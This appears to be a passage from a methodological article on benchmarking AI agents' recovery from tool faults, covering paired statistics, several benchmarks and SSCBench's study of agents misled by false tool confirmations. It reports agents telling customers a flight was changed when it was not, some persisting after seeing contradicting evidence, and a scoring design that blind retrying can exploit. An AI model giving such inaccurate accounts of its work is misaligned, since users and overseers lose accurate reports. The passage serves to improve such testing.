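An agent that needs two calls and makes eight has a cost of 0.75. A failed task always has a cost of 1, so a high average could mean either wasted calls or failed tasks. Reporting the cost separately for successful runs distinguishes the two.

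### A paired comparison of 200 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts each of 200 tasks twice, once without a fault and once with a fault that it could overcome. This example excludes impossible tasks because even a perfect agent could not complete them.

| | Passes with the fault | Fails with the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes clean | 86 | 44 | 130 |
| Fails clean | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

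The agent passes 65% of the tasks clean and 48% with faults, a drop of 17 percentage points. Only the tasks with different outcomes affect this figure. If b tasks pass only clean, c pass only with faults, and n is the total,

drop = (b − c) / n = (44 − 10) / 200 = 17 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(54 − 5.78) / 200 ≈ 3.5 points

The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 to 24 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would widen it to about 7 to 27. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 44 to 10 would arise about once in 300,000 tests if faults made no difference.

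Some of the 44 losses are due to chance, because the agent's choices vary between runs. This is probably also why it passed 10 tasks only with faults. A second set of clean runs would show how much the results vary. If 12 tasks passed the first time and failed the second, roughly 12 of the 44 losses might have happened without the fault. The 17-point drop does not need adjusting for this, because chance gains offset chance losses on average.

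Closely related tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. Gupta's main experiment used nine tasks, in three families of three. Treating the tasks as independent gave a p-value of 0.016 for the harm the advice did to GPT-4o mini. Treating each family as one unit gave 0.25, the lowest value this two-sided test can produce with three units. Repeated runs of one task are also related, so testers should resample whole tasks when they calculate a confidence interval.

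To find out whether training helped, testers should compare the old and new agents on the same faulted tasks. A small drop in performance can reflect a weak agent, as can a small gap in NoisyAgent.

### Six faults on the first call

AgentRobustBench (Zhou et al., first released as RobustBench-TC) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks, each with six runtime faults: a timeout, a rate limit, an authentication error, a server error, malformed data and a changed parameter. The fault always occurs on the first call, and the agent gets full credit if its next call is correct.

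Accuracy fell by about 29 percentage points on average. These are some of the results, with the accuracy after a fault calculated from the reported drop:

| Model | No fault | After a fault | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% | 34.4% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 38.0% | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9% | 49.9% | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 37.7% | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 43.3% | 27.6 |

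Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop of all 21 models, but it was less accurate after a fault than the other four models in the table. The type of fault made little difference compared with the choice of model.

Putting the fault at the same point for every agent makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the right response predictable. An agent that always repeats a correct first call gets full marks, whether or not it understands the error. If it instead reports that permission was denied, it gets no marks, even though that may be the best it can do with a real service.

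Like Bench2Robust, the benchmark cannot reveal a double charge. It also includes no silent or persistent faults, and nothing happens after the scored call. The results therefore show whether an agent can make a correct call after an error, but not whether it can tell when to retry, switch tools or stop.

### Explicit and silent failures

ToolMaze covers more of these choices. Zhu and colleagues built 400 multi-step tasks from 270 simulated tools, whose responses come from fixed code. Each task runs without a fault and with four kinds of fault, which may be explicit or silent and transient or persistent. When a task offers equivalent tools, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. A quarter of the tasks have no equivalent tools, so the correct response to a persistent fault in those tasks is to stop.

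Each of nine models did the tasks with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. A model also succeeds on a faulted task if it correctly stops when there is no remaining way to complete it.

| Model | Warning | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, persistent | Silent, transient | Silent, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
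| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 44.5% | 48.8% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |

With the warning, transient explicit errors barely reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance. Silent faults remained much harder for all nine models. In runs that encountered the fault, the models recovered on average from 81% of transient explicit faults but about 28% of transient silent ones. For persistent faults, they recovered from 38% of explicit ones and about 18% of silent ones. The average gap between explicit and silent faults was 37 percentage points.

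These silent faults were often easier to spot than the ones an agent might encounter in real use. They included physically impossible values, missing fields and contradictions within a response. A plausible but outdated order status is harder to notice, so ToolMaze may understate the problem. The flaw in the test software may also have lowered some scores by an unknown amount.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with five kinds of faults. Every task remains solvable despite the faults. The best of the 12 models tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of them.

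| Fault | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives with an added unit or inside another field | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool's documentation uses an outdated field name | 42% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out | 33% |
| Conflict between sources | Two tools disagree, or one is incomplete | 32% |
| Invocation error | An argument is lost on the way to the tool | 26% |

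Explicit execution failures were harder here than output drift, which gives no error but changes only the form of a correct value. ToolMaze's silent faults change the content. The five kinds of fault also affect different tasks, and Tian and colleagues don't report clean scores for each kind, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. ToolMaze compares explicit and silent failures better because it applies both to the same tasks.

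ToolBench-X is more informative about why agents fail. On a subset of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points lower with faults than without. Tian and colleagues gave each model a second chance at the tasks it had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. The models could therefore recover from most of these failures once they knew the cause. Deployed agents rarely get such a hint or even learn that they have failed.

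After the first failed call, strong and weak models alike tried the same tool again in 44–76% of runs. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite retried often, and so did GPT-4o, which solved only 35.9% of the tasks. A test that counts retries without checking whether they suited the fault would not distinguish these two models.

### Whether larger models cope better

In a study whose title includes "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. The agents did 25 tasks on real MCP servers, three times in each condition. To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes in public MCP projects. In the resulting mix, 91% of the faults were persistent and 71% were explicit errors.

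The average task-completion score, given by a judge model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Part of that drop probably came from persistent faults that made some tasks impossible, and the score doesn't separate those tasks from ones where the agent recovered poorly. The study also provides little evidence about retrying, since only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent.

The evidence on scale is weaker than the title suggests. The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one (estimated difference −0.01, 95% interval −0.39 to 0.37), but the interval is wide enough that the study could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. The two models also had similar scores without faults, so the comparison can't show much about whether a more capable model recovers better. The larger model also encountered more faults per run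 (4.6 compared with 3.9).

Zhu and colleagues make a related claim from six open models in ToolMaze. For each tenfold increase in size, success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.9 points, but the recovery rate rose by only 4.9. However, the three Qwen models among them, with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, each solved about 42% of the fault-free tasks, so the trend seems to depend heavily on differences between developers. AgentRobustBench compares sizes within one family, and Qwen3-14B did better after a fault than both the 8B and the 32B model.

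So a developer can't assume a larger model will handle faults better, but these studies don't show capability is irrelevant. In a later GitLab experiment by Gupta, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed recoverable case. With neutral feedback, GPT-4o mini completed only 5 of 12 cases in which the request had never been sent. All these cases come from three related tasks, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

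The agent's framework may also affect how it handles failure. After a fault, one of the three frameworks in the MCP study tended to try another tool, while the other two more often stopped calling tools. Testers should use the framework the agent will have in deployment.

### What the agent had seen

Another problem with tests of silent faults is that different mistakes by the agent can lead to the same false claim. Suppose a customer asks to change a flight, and the tool returns "success" without changing the reservation. The agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed. It may have read the unchanged reservation first and ignored it, or it may never have checked.

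*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each case occurs. It ran five models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, using a faulted version of a task only if the model had solved the clean one. In the main analysis of the flight-change fault, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
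|---|---|
| Before first using the confirmation | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The total of 101 shows that false confirmations often mislead agents. It doesn't show that agents ignore contradicting evidence, because they had such evidence at the time in only 17 of these runs. Results also differed greatly between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation and relied on the confirmation in all 30 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and was misled once.

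Small details of the tools can change these results. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

An agent can miss an error even when the evidence is in front of it. In another fault, He and colleagues moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same response, but agents relied on the false return date in all 149 runs.

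Testers can adjust the procedure for silent faults as follows:

1. Before the test, confirm that the agent could find contradicting evidence with its normal tools and permissions. With an emulator, lookups must draw on a stored record, or they may repeat the false result.
2. In each run, log when the false response arrived, when the agent had seen enough to contradict it, and when it first used the affected information.
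3. Report reliance separately for runs with evidence before use, after use and never, with the total number of runs in each group.
4. Score avoiding the error, correcting the claim later and repairing its effects as three separate results.

The last two steps can change the apparent ranking of agents. Of the 27 runs in which the evidence arrived too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. Of the 17 that made the claim despite having the evidence in time, 14 still endorsed it at the end. But an agent can withdraw the claim without rebooking the flight, so only the stored reservation can show whether it fixed the problem.

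Testers should check the logged events by hand in a sample of runs. When He and colleagues gave a language model the details of each fault, it identified fairly well overall whether the agent had relied on the false information, but it found the exact step where reliance began in only 49% of cases. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 20 faulted runs where there was none.

The groups need different training. An agent that never checks needs tasks where checking helps it succeed, if such faults are common enough in real use to justify the effort. An agent that reads the unchanged reservation and still announces the new flight needs practice at noticing contradictions, and more lookups alone are unlikely to help it.
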